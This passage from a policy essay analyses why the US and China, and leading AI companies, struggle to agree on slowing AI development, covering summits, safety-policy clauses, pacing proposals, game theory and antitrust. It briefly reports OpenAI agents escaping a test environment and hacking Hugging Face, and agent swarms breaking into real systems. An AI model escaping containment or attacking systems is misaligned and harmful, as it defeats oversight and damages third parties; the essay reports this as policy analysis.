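| 7 months | 12% | 9% | 1.0 | 6.8 |
| 10 months | 9% | 3% | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| 13 months | 5% | 1% | 4.4 | 8.4 |

The laggard will sign without getting anything in return if the gap is below about five and a half months, but wants knowledge in exchange if the gap is larger. At every gap in the table, there are terms that suit both sides, but the benefit they have to share shrinks as the gap grows. The agreement removes a 47 percent risk of disaster when the gap is three months, but only a 12 percent risk when it is 13 months. At large gaps, the expense of inspections or the danger of leaks could easily outweigh the benefit.

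In this example, a misjudgement can help the two sides reach an agreement. A laggard that thought it was three months behind when it was really ten would sign without asking for anything in return, but would refuse if it learned the true gap.

The commitment problem is harder to avoid. Suppose the gap is ten months and the leader hands over four months' worth of knowledge. If both keep the agreement, the leader's chance of a safe win rises from 68 to 88 percent and the laggard's from 9 to 12 percent. But the laggard can then secretly halve its precautions, which raises its chance to 25 percent and cuts the leader's to 50 percent, below the 68 percent it had without a deal. Handing over the knowledge in instalments would limit this loss, but the leader could not take back what it had already shared.

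### From Geneva to Shenzhen

When Xi met President Biden in Woodside, California, in November 2023, the Chinese side seemed serious about an emergency channel for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. The two leaders authorised talks between officials, which took place in Geneva in May 2024.

American officials met a Chinese delegation in Geneva to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. Four people who attended told a newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. The meeting produced no agreement. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials "naturally" saw an American proposal to limit any capability as "a trap". He also thought they were less convinced than the Americans that AI would soon match people at most tasks, and so saw loss of control as a remote risk. Daniel Remler,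 who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubted that the Chinese side was as uninterested as it seemed.

The two countries reached an accord on AI and nuclear weapons in Peru that November. The Los Angeles Times describes it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, but the leaders' published wording covered only human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side had to slow its AI research or admit inspectors. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but the team did not seem very interested.

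By the Beijing summit in May 2026, Washington wanted an emergency channel again. The preparations took place amid a dispute over distillation, and Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities of stealing frontier AI on an "industrial scale". The leaders discussed a dialogue on AI but did not formally set one up. Neither government mentioned AI in its official summary, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The summit did charter a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, judged the summit a failure on AI. Fudan University (2026) was more optimistic and thought it had helped move AI into a practical dialogue between the two governments.

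On 20 September Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The United States proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, and Bessent announced that the dialogue now existed. The talks went ahead even though the dispute over distillation had worsened. Twelve days earlier, American agencies had said that distillation by Chinese companies probably took place with "Chinese government awareness", an allegation that was not in the spring memo. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an alert system required only an acceptance of shared vulnerabilities, not strategic trust.

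Trump and Xi approved both the dialogue and the channel at the Washington summit that week. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists them as the seventh of eight results. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), while the Chinese ministry called it the "AI Dialogue".

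At the summit, Xi appealed for AI to stay under human control, while Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Trump would neither slow down nor share technology because the United States was "at least a year" ahead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the results might be close to the most the relationship could support. He considered China behind but close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

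In mid-November, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Neither side has to know the capability gap to solve these practical problems.

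Bessent wanted the next exchange to cover more than alerts. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two sides would share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected to bring up pre-release checks on advanced systems. China's list of summit results had mentioned neither subject.

Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The Treasury, which Bessent heads, was therefore responsible for both the AI dialogue and one of China's main complaints.

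The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions involving AI. They did not put this in writing, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement also left open what counts as a major military action and how much human involvement is enough, and both governments had reason to prefer that vagueness. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, but he said in a speech in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

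China's commerce ministry said that the new chip rules violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended its suspension of limits on exports of gallium and other critical minerals to the United States. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, as saying that Beijing was "having some patience" and still had many options. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December, before their trade truce was to expire on 10 January.

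### What each side wants a deal to preserve

American supporters and opponents of pacing mostly agree that the United States should stay ahead. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

But it is unclear how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian recalls putting this question to people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before any slowdown. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they supported implied that a larger lead was always better. A better estimate of the lead will not change the position of someone who has no threshold in mind.

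Qian thinks this anxiety rests partly on misjudging China's wider position rather than its benchmark scores. Qian says people treat Chinese ambitions as achievements, count resources that do little for frontier models, and generalise from a few striking examples. If Qian is right, accurate beliefs about that wider position could matter more than another estimate of the gap. But correcting six popular arguments may not help much if a fear of losing makes people look for others.

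Chinese officials have objected to measures that would restrict their country's ability to catch up. They can also argue that American companies are creating the danger by racing towards AI that surpasses people, and so should be the ones to stop. The Los Angeles Times suggests this would be a strong argument in negotiations. It would be less persuasive if China secretly had a similar programme. Matt Sheehan described Americans wondering whether China's focus on AI applications was a "fake out" for a project hidden in the mountains.

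China's suspicion that the United States wants to contain it has some basis in both the chip controls and Amodei's plan. With better intelligence about American motives, China would confirm this suspicion but also learn that many of the Americans who want to contain it sincerely fear a disaster.

On the American side, Remler and others worry that Beijing will emphasise how far behind it is to win concessions. The Los Angeles Times mentions two precedents, China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity deal with President Obama, which Washington later saw as bad for American companies. The prospect of concessions gives China a reason to exaggerate the gap and American officials a reason to distrust what it says, as in Fearon's account of why rivals do not simply share the facts.

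**Chip controls** could be part of a bargain. Access to American chips is easier to withdraw than shared knowledge, because a supplier can stop renting out computers if the customer breaks a promise. The Institute for Progress had forecast that rented overseas data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent. The United States could in principle offer to restore some of the rented compute in exchange for inspections or limits on training. Chips that Chinese companies buy outright would be harder to withdraw. Offering Nvidia H200s may also not be much of a concession, since Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of those they are allowed to buy.

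No such offer is on record, and making one would carry a serious risk for the United States, because China could train a better model before anyone caught it cheating. Chinese leaders might not want their AI industry to depend on computers that Washington could switch off. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, thought Beijing's priority was to stop a spiral of new controls.

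An end to distillation is harder to trade because the two sides disagree about whether it is happening on the scale alleged. A Chinese promise to stop could look like a confession and would be hard to verify. Ending distillation would also cut off an informal transfer of knowledge, which the United States might then have to replace with a formal one. If that widened the gap from seven months to 13, the leader in the worked example would have to hand over more than four months' worth of knowledge, instead of one, to keep the laggard interested in complete safety.

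### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

Parrack argues that Washington is worrying about its lead in models when its ninefold advantage in compute matters more. Washington could limit how much compute companies use for research without restricting how widely they sell or use AI. In Parrack's view, it could even use twice as much compute for research as China and put the rest into safety and security.

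A developer that slows down might also lose less time than it seems. Parrack points out that accidents have already forced OpenAI to pause training and cancel a release, which set it back weeks or months. The company has also notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A more careful developer might avoid some of these delays. It could also use the slowdown to protect its models from spies, since a rival that stole them could quickly erase its lead.

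These arguments are plausible, but accidents are weak evidence that a slower company would finish first. OpenAI's pauses lasted weeks or months, while a serious pacing agreement could last for years. A company willing to pay for both can also strengthen its security without slowing its research.

One of three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate. If three equal Chinese companies did this, a leading American company's 3.5-fold advantage would shrink to about 1.2-fold. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, the American company's research would then be only 8 percent faster. The United States could respond by pooling too, but this would require competitors to share secrets.

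Export controls might also fail during the slowdown. If a leading Chinese company doubled its compute, the American company's advantage in research speed would fall from about 1.9-fold to 1.3-fold. Parrack's plan therefore depends on the controls that Beijing most wants removed, and it would be hard to combine with a deal that gave China more chips.

The remaining objection is that the United States might accidentally lose its lead. This is a serious worry because estimates of the gap range from three to ten months, so a six-month pause could be harmless or put China ahead. The United States could slow down in stages and test Chinese models as they were released, but it would learn late about any kept private. Having more compute would help it recover, unless China could use its new lead immediately, for example to break into American systems. The United States may then be unable to make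 up for having less capable AI workers, even with nine times as many.

Parrack's case is strongest for a modest slowdown that the United States could reverse quickly. Parrack treats a large American lead as a reason to slow down, while Trump treats it as a reason not to.

### Which failures better estimates would have cured

The table applies the counterfactual test to the talks. It gives a judgement on whether each failure would still have happened if both governments had known the true capability gap and nothing else had changed.

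| What the parties failed to agree | Main obstacle | Would accurate estimates have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Any joint step at Geneva, 2024 | China doubted the danger and wanted to discuss export controls | Probably not |
| A formal AI dialogue in Beijing, May 2026 | Distrust and an unsettled format | Probably not |
| A slowdown in Washington, September 2026 | Trump wanted to keep the lead | Possibly, but they could also have hurt |
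| Working rules for the incident channel | No agreed thresholds or staff | No |
| Monitoring of the Shenzhen understanding | Military secrecy and undefined terms | No |

The failure to agree in Beijing is the easiest to judge, because the same governments agreed on a dialogue and a channel four months later. The measured gap for open-weight models was about four months both times, so something other than a better estimate of the gap must explain the later agreement, perhaps only that officials had more time to prepare.

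The Washington case is less clear. Trump's claim that the United States leads by "at least a year" is at or above the top of the range of estimates for models, even allowing for unreleased ones. If he had thought the lead was seven months, he might have seen more value in restraining China, or he might equally have decided that the United States had no time to spare, as Bessent did when he argued against a pause. Trump's figure is also close to some estimates of how far behind China would be if it could not copy American work, so better information might not have changed it much.

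Limits on training are harder to judge because neither government is known to have proposed any to the other. Accurate estimates of relative capability could have removed one reason for not proposing them. But neither side could have learned from those estimates how fast the other would progress over the next year, and China could still have objected to a permanent second place.

Accurate beliefs about the risks of AI might have mattered more than accurate beliefs about relative capability. At the 2024 Geneva talks, the Chinese delegation thought loss of control was a remote concern. By September 2026, swarms of agents had broken into real systems, and both governments wanted to hear about such incidents. If the delegation had foreseen this in 2024, it might have agreed then to a channel for reporting them, though that would have been a much weaker measure than a limit on development.

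### The alarm over Mythos

Anthropic withheld its Mythos model, which appeared in April 2026, from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over the model in Washington and Beijing had prompted quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel. The Trump administration had ignored Sullivan's advice to continue the talks, but he said its attitude had changed within weeks.

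American beliefs about the gap had barely changed. Bessent put the lead at three to six months that April, the same estimate Sacks had given in January 2025. If the believed gap had been the main obstacle to talks, their revival at that point would be hard to explain. A change in the perceived danger explains it better, at least on the American side.

In Beijing, fear of the technology is harder to separate from fear of being behind. One contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* wrote that China feared American companies would develop powerful hacking tools and deny it access, leaving Chinese networks exposed. Remler said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", which suggests that they now thought the gap with the United States was larger. That belief may have made China more willing to talk.

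Other factors also pushed the governments together. Both wanted to preserve their trade truce, and Xi had reason to seek calm before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027. The July attack on Hugging Face came between the Beijing summit and the agreement on an incident channel, so Mythos alone does not explain the later progress. The nuclear accord came well before Mythos, so not every agreement required an alarming model.

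The alarm also had limits. Trump has dismissed warnings of AI catastrophe as a "hoax", and a government that fears hacking has a reason to want the strongest hacking model for itself.

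## Why AI companies struggle to agree among themselves

By early December 2026, the leading American AI companies had agreed on nothing stronger than September's voluntary accord, which does not limit what they build or how fast they build it. Yet they ought to find it easier to agree than the US and Chinese governments do, because they work under the same laws, they can test one another's models as soon as these are released, and several of their leaders say they want to slow down.

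### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safeguards OpenAI needs before it deploys a model with dangerous abilities in biology, hacking or AI research. If another developer builds or releases such a model without comparable protection, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, since its safeguards would then do less to reduce the danger to the world. It first has to confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also has to announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it.

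GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development, regardless of what other companies did, if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

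The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. It gave up an unconditional promise because of this forecast about its rivals, and nobody can yet say whether the forecast was right.

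The table compares the clauses in the two policies. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if, roughly, it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or has helped double the pace of AI progress.

| Policy | What the company must establish about rivals | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A developer has built or released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, but not to that developer's level |
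| Anthropic, in the lead | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Anthropic delays until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| Anthropic, among careful rivals | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Anthropic delays until it matches their precautions |
| Anthropic, behind on one safeguard | A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | Anthropic makes a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

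Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended its safeguards to the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too.

### How such a clause turns a belief into a decision

Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and a three-month lead, and regards any lead of more than a month as significant. If it judges its lead correctly, its promise to delay could hold it back for up to two months. If it thinks its lead is only three weeks, the promise doesn't require it to delay at all. If it overestimated its lead, it would wait while a rival overtook it.

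Anthropic has promised to pause only if it has clear evidence that its conditions for pausing are met. If it is unsure, it is no more bound to pause than if the conditions were not met. It admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it has not promised to.

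Each additional competitor makes the evidence harder to obtain. Suppose "clear evidence" means 90 percent confidence that nobody else will soon have a highly capable model. If Anthropic has one rival, with a 5 percent chance of having such a model soon, it can be 95 percent confident. With four such rivals whose chances are independent, its confidence falls to 0.95⁴, or 81 percent, and the promise no longer applies. The same arithmetic applies to the promise about careful rivals, since a company 95 percent sure of each of four competitors' precautions would be only 81 percent sure of all four.

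Mistakes about capability are less of a problem for OpenAI's clause, because OpenAI can test a rival's model once it is released. Judging the rival's safeguards is harder. OpenAI considers any public evidence of the protections on other companies' comparable models when it decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient, so it could easily underrate the protections of a company that keeps them secret.

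If every company had a clause like OpenAI's, that kind of error alone could drive safeguards steadily down. Imagine two companies whose safeguards both score 80 out of 100. If each knows the other's score, neither has grounds to relax. But if each thinks the other scores 70, each may go down to 71. If both still underrate each other by ten points, each then sees a rival at 61 and may go down to 62. OpenAI's other conditions would probably interrupt this decline, especially the duty to share information showing that it is still the safer company.

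### The proposals of 2026

Joint restraint gained support after 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He said it had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare.

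A week later, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to help build the tools a slowdown would need. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that senior executives were among those who signed.

Support was uneven across companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves a copy of the list from 28 July, which has 1,134 signatures. Anthropic's employees account for 533, OpenAI's for 330, Google's for 191, Meta's for 62, and everyone else, including Musk's company, for 18. Google employs far more people than Anthropic, so its 191 signatures represent a much smaller share of its staff. OpenAI also endorsed the effort as a company, but in its statement, which appears in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi), it expected a need for pacing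 only "at some point in the future".

By September some leaders thought that point had come. On 6 September Pachocki (2026) recalled in *An Alien Mind* the night in 2023 when early results convinced him he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. According to Diario TI's *El científico jefe de OpenAI pide frenar el escalado de IA*, he wanted shared thresholds, outside audits, and voluntary pauses by developers that could not show they had the risks under control.

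Amodei's essay followed within a week. It proposed three steps, of which Anthropic could take only the first, embedded evaluators, alone. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and the third was for governments to seek a global arrangement. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also backed a slowdown, but none of the replies committed a company to a limit.

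The White House accord came closer to an agreement. Its signatories accepted four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team that tests them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. They also promised to meet regularly to set standards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called the accord morally binding. He told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

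In November, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed that developers promise not to exceed a set level of capability, measured by perplexity and other tests, until they could monitor AI better. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that he expected AI to contribute to fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, perhaps faster than safety work could keep up. No other developer had agreed to the idea when The Vanguard USA covered it.

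Altman and Brockman developed the proposal on 30 November. It would limit how far AI may surpass people. The limit could rise as safeguards improved, but developers would have to prove at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company also said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

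Amodei's second essay, published a few hours earlier, proposed a waiting period that would slow each generation of models, while OpenAI's limit would stop everyone at the same point. The choice affects who gains. A shared limit would stop the leader first and let the others catch up until they reached it too. A waiting period would delay every developer at the frontier by about the same time, but it wouldn't delay laggards if it applied only to models that advance the frontier. Companies that all want to slow down could therefore still disagree about how.

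### What companies did alone

OpenAI says it temporarily stopped training and evaluating its strongest models in September to work on safety and security. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company also dropped plans to release a successor to its Astra model after worse results in safety tests. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be cautious without falling behind.

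Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. The company was also training sensitive models on isolated computers and had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. It promised to extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

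The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of its length. The estimate comes from a model and could be well off, but the postponement could plausibly be much shorter than the delay, because Anthropic continued smaller research projects and its competitors did not stop. The delay could still be worthwhile if it prevents a theft or produces a better-behaved model.

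Anthropic also barred itself from using a new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training. How much time a company loses under such a rule depends on how much the new model would speed up research. If the new model makes research 10 percent faster than the previous one did, the company could do 14 days of work with the old model in 12.7 days with the new one, so it loses 1.3 days.

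| Speed-up from the new model | Research time lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 days | 8 days |
| 50% | 4.7 days | 30 days |
| 100% | 7 days | 45 days |

A waiting period therefore sacrifices little progress when AI contributes little to its own development, and much more when that contribution is large. That is when Amodei thinks slowing down is most necessary, but it is also when companies are more tempted to break the waiting period.

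Rivals kept releasing models. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and said that the last ranked first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A Google manager had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". These releases are poor evidence that Google exploited Anthropic's delay, because Google must have trained most of the models before Amodei announced the delay. Anthropic also released models during these months; Tech Trenches lists Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more on 9 November.

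### Free riders and holdouts

When one company slows down, it bears most of the burden, while its competitors share the benefit of a safer industry. Suppose there are five companies, and each one that slows down loses 3 points but gives all five, including itself, 1 point. If all five slow down, each gets 5 − 3 = 2. If only four do, the fifth gets 4. Whatever the others do, a company gains 2 by refusing, because it avoids losing 3 and gives up only 1. All five may therefore keep racing even if they know they would be better off if they all slowed down.

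A company can try to solve the problem by promising to slow down only if every rival does. In the example, nobody would then gain by refusing, because a refusal would end the slowdown and leave everyone with 0. But a single company could still refuse for its own reasons and end the slowdown. Tech Trenches criticized a conditional pledge by Anthropic in June on these grounds, calling it a promise that "never has to be kept" because some rival would always refuse.

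The companies could instead promise to slow down if at least four of the five did so. The agreement would then survive one holdout, and the four would get 1 each, but every company would prefer to be the holdout and get 4. If only three slowed down, they would gain little or nothing. An agreement among a few leaders might therefore fail even if they trusted one another completely, and new competitors would make agreement harder still.

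Some safety practices spread without any agreement. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. After a few such messages, Amodei says, other companies usually become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, who quotes the story, thinks the effects are usually good but worries that applicants may praise a practice to seem a good fit. Competition can spread practices that help a company hire, but it is much less likely to spread a long delay, because a rival that adopted one would give its recruits and customers a reason to leave.

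### Competition law

American competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better products could look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Within days, the lawsuit by AI subscribers showed that even publicly supporting a slowdown could get companies sued.

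A safety motive may not be a sufficient defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that such competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court answered that anyone who thought competition itself was harmful should take the argument to Congress. AI companies could try to distinguish their case, since they would still compete on price and quality, but they might still lose.

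Antitrust law allows one company to slow down by itself, and several to lobby together for a rule that binds them all. Technical safety standards are also easier to defend than an agreement about when to train or release models. The accord's regular meetings on standards and the companies' habit of announcing delays separately both fit this pattern. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not plan to challenge an arrangement, but customers could still sue, and only Congress could remove the risk completely.

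Competition law can also make misjudgement worse. If rivals tell one another about their future training runs, capacity or release dates, a court may treat this as evidence of collusion. Yet a company needs this information to know whether others are slowing down. Companies would probably face less legal risk if an independent body reported only whether each had kept to a standard.

The law explains only part of the failure, however. An exemption would let the five companies in the example sign an agreement, but each could still hope to leave the slowing down to the others.

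### Investors

AI companies need enormous sums for compute, and investors may prefer a company that does not stop development. Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November after raising $81.3 billion. A listed company that slows down risks a lower share price, which makes it more expensive to raise money for the next model.

Investors have so far shown little sign of penalizing Anthropic for its delay. Its shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning the delay became news, according to Tech Trenches. But index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining several international indexes. The announcement was also only partly new, since Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had disclosed a delay of more than a month, and the price may have reflected that from the start. We can't infer from this how investors would react to a delay of a year.

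### Whether incumbents are protecting themselves

Many critics think that AI companies warn about danger because regulation would help them. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He later said that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices that issue American driving licences (Kahn 2026). According to Freedom Bunker, the AI entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objected in November that companies with many lawyers would write the rules and keep newcomers out. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's fears conveniently crush his competition.

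Tech Trenches adds that outsiders cannot check the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. The company also decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt from its 14-day rule.

The simplest reply is that the fear is genuine. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) drew on long experience with corporate claims to conclude that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark were not faking their concern. Albergotti also quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepted that Anthropic's staff were worried but called the company hypocritical for building the technology anyway. A rule may be unfair even if its supporters are sincere. Kahn gives a different reply, that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

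Different safety proposals would burden different developers. Audits and risk reports are a bigger burden for a small developer than for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so they could protect incumbents. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork, though a law might not do so. A waiting period for frontier models could instead help the leaders' competitors. If it applied only to developers at the frontier, a company three months behind could use a 60-day wait to make up as much as two-thirds of the gap. The criticism that AI companies propose safety rules out of self-interest is therefore much stronger against expensive paperwork than against the speed limit that Amodei wants.

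Suspicion can obstruct an agreement even when it is unfair. A competitor that thinks Anthropic's plan is a commercial trick will expect Anthropic to cheat or to choose terms that favor itself. Some critics who take the danger seriously also distrust the strategy. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to superintelligence itself to set a good example.

### How badly the companies misjudge one another

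The leading American companies are close in capability and can test one another's released models, so they are unlikely to have failed to agree because they misjudged each other's public capabilities. Accurate beliefs could even discourage restraint. A company that knows three rivals are two months behind has good reason to fear losing its lead during a six-month pause. Under Anthropic's policy, such a small lead might not count as significant.

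Private models make it easier for companies to misjudge each other's capabilities, especially when the companies are this close. A company that sees Google report early signs of self-improvement may fear that Google has something much stronger internally, and public tests cannot show whether it does. OpenAI accepted some commercial disadvantage to reduce this uncertainty by publishing its perplexity figures, which Pachocki wrote gave competitors a clearer picture of where it stood. Altman hoped that discussing the measure would help the companies carry out the accord, according to thezvi. Anthropic published its own figures within two weeks. The exchange was useful, but it came too late in the year to show whether such openness leads to a limit.

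The companies probably know least about one another's precautions. OpenAI has said that it does not know whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if it has strong evidence that they are careful. If all the leading developers had good safeguards and could prove it, then even without a new agreement, Anthropic would have to delay whenever its own were worse, and OpenAI would have no grounds to lower its requirements.

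Better information about rivals could reveal that an important developer has weak safeguards. That would give OpenAI grounds to relax its own and would release Anthropic from its promise to match the others. The auditors that the accord's signatories must hire by the end of December could provide some of this information. But if each company chooses its own auditor and standard, the audits will be of limited use to rivals, because two companies could both pass without knowing whether they had passed the same test.

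## Domestic politics in Washington, Beijing and Brussels

A law could bind companies that would refuse to join a voluntary slowdown, and a treaty could bind countries, but governments need support at home for either. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. A government bargains with other governments and, at the same time, with the legislators, companies, officials and voters whose support it needs, so it can sign only agreements that it can also get accepted at home.

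Putnam used the term "win-set" for all the agreements that a country would accept at home. Suppose the United States offered to restore some of the overseas computing that Chinese companies used to rent, in exchange for an inspected limit on training. If Congress would restore at most 20 percent of that computing and Chinese leaders could not defend a deal for less than 30 percent, the win-sets would not overlap and there would be no deal, even if both presidents wanted one. Misjudgement would explain this failure if Congress would have gone up to 40 percent with an accurate view of the capability gap, but not if it would have stopped at 20 percent anyway.

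Leaders can also veto a deal that their country would accept. A leader who wants a deal may exaggerate domestic opposition to get better terms.

A leader who says that a rival makes restraint impossible may be mistaken, using a convenient argument, or unwilling to agree no matter what the rival does. More than one of these can be true, but each should leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence one would expect |
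|---|---|
| The leader holds a false belief | Private estimates match the public claim, and policy changes when they are corrected |
| The leader uses a belief he or she may not hold | The claim changes with the audience, or the leader ignores it when it is inconvenient |
| The leader would refuse anyway | Policy stays the same when estimates change, and the leader has other reasons |

### Trump's refusal of a slowdown

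The day after Amodei's September essay, Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep the lead. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warning of dangers that would not occur. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said China would overtake the United States if Congress rushed to regulate.

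Trump and Johnson reached the same conclusion, although Trump described America's lead as secure and Johnson described it as fragile. That suggests the size of the lead mattered little to either of them, though someone could believe without contradiction that America is well ahead and that a long moratorium would waste its advantage.

David Sacks replied "go ahead" to Amodei and Altman. He said he would support them slowing down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and told them to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. This is hard to reconcile with the view that an American slowdown would let China win, since Anthropic and OpenAI build most of the best American models. But Sacks may have said this only because he thought they were bluffing.

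The administration's chip policy also fits poorly with Trump's slogan that "whoever wins AI, wins". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May. That many chips would be enough for about five simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's, at roughly 160,000 chips each. None had been shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its shipments. But NDTV reports that Washington also has to avoid provoking Beijing into restricting the rare earths used in missiles and drones. The approvals therefore show that beating China was not Trump's only priority, but they don't show that he was insincere.

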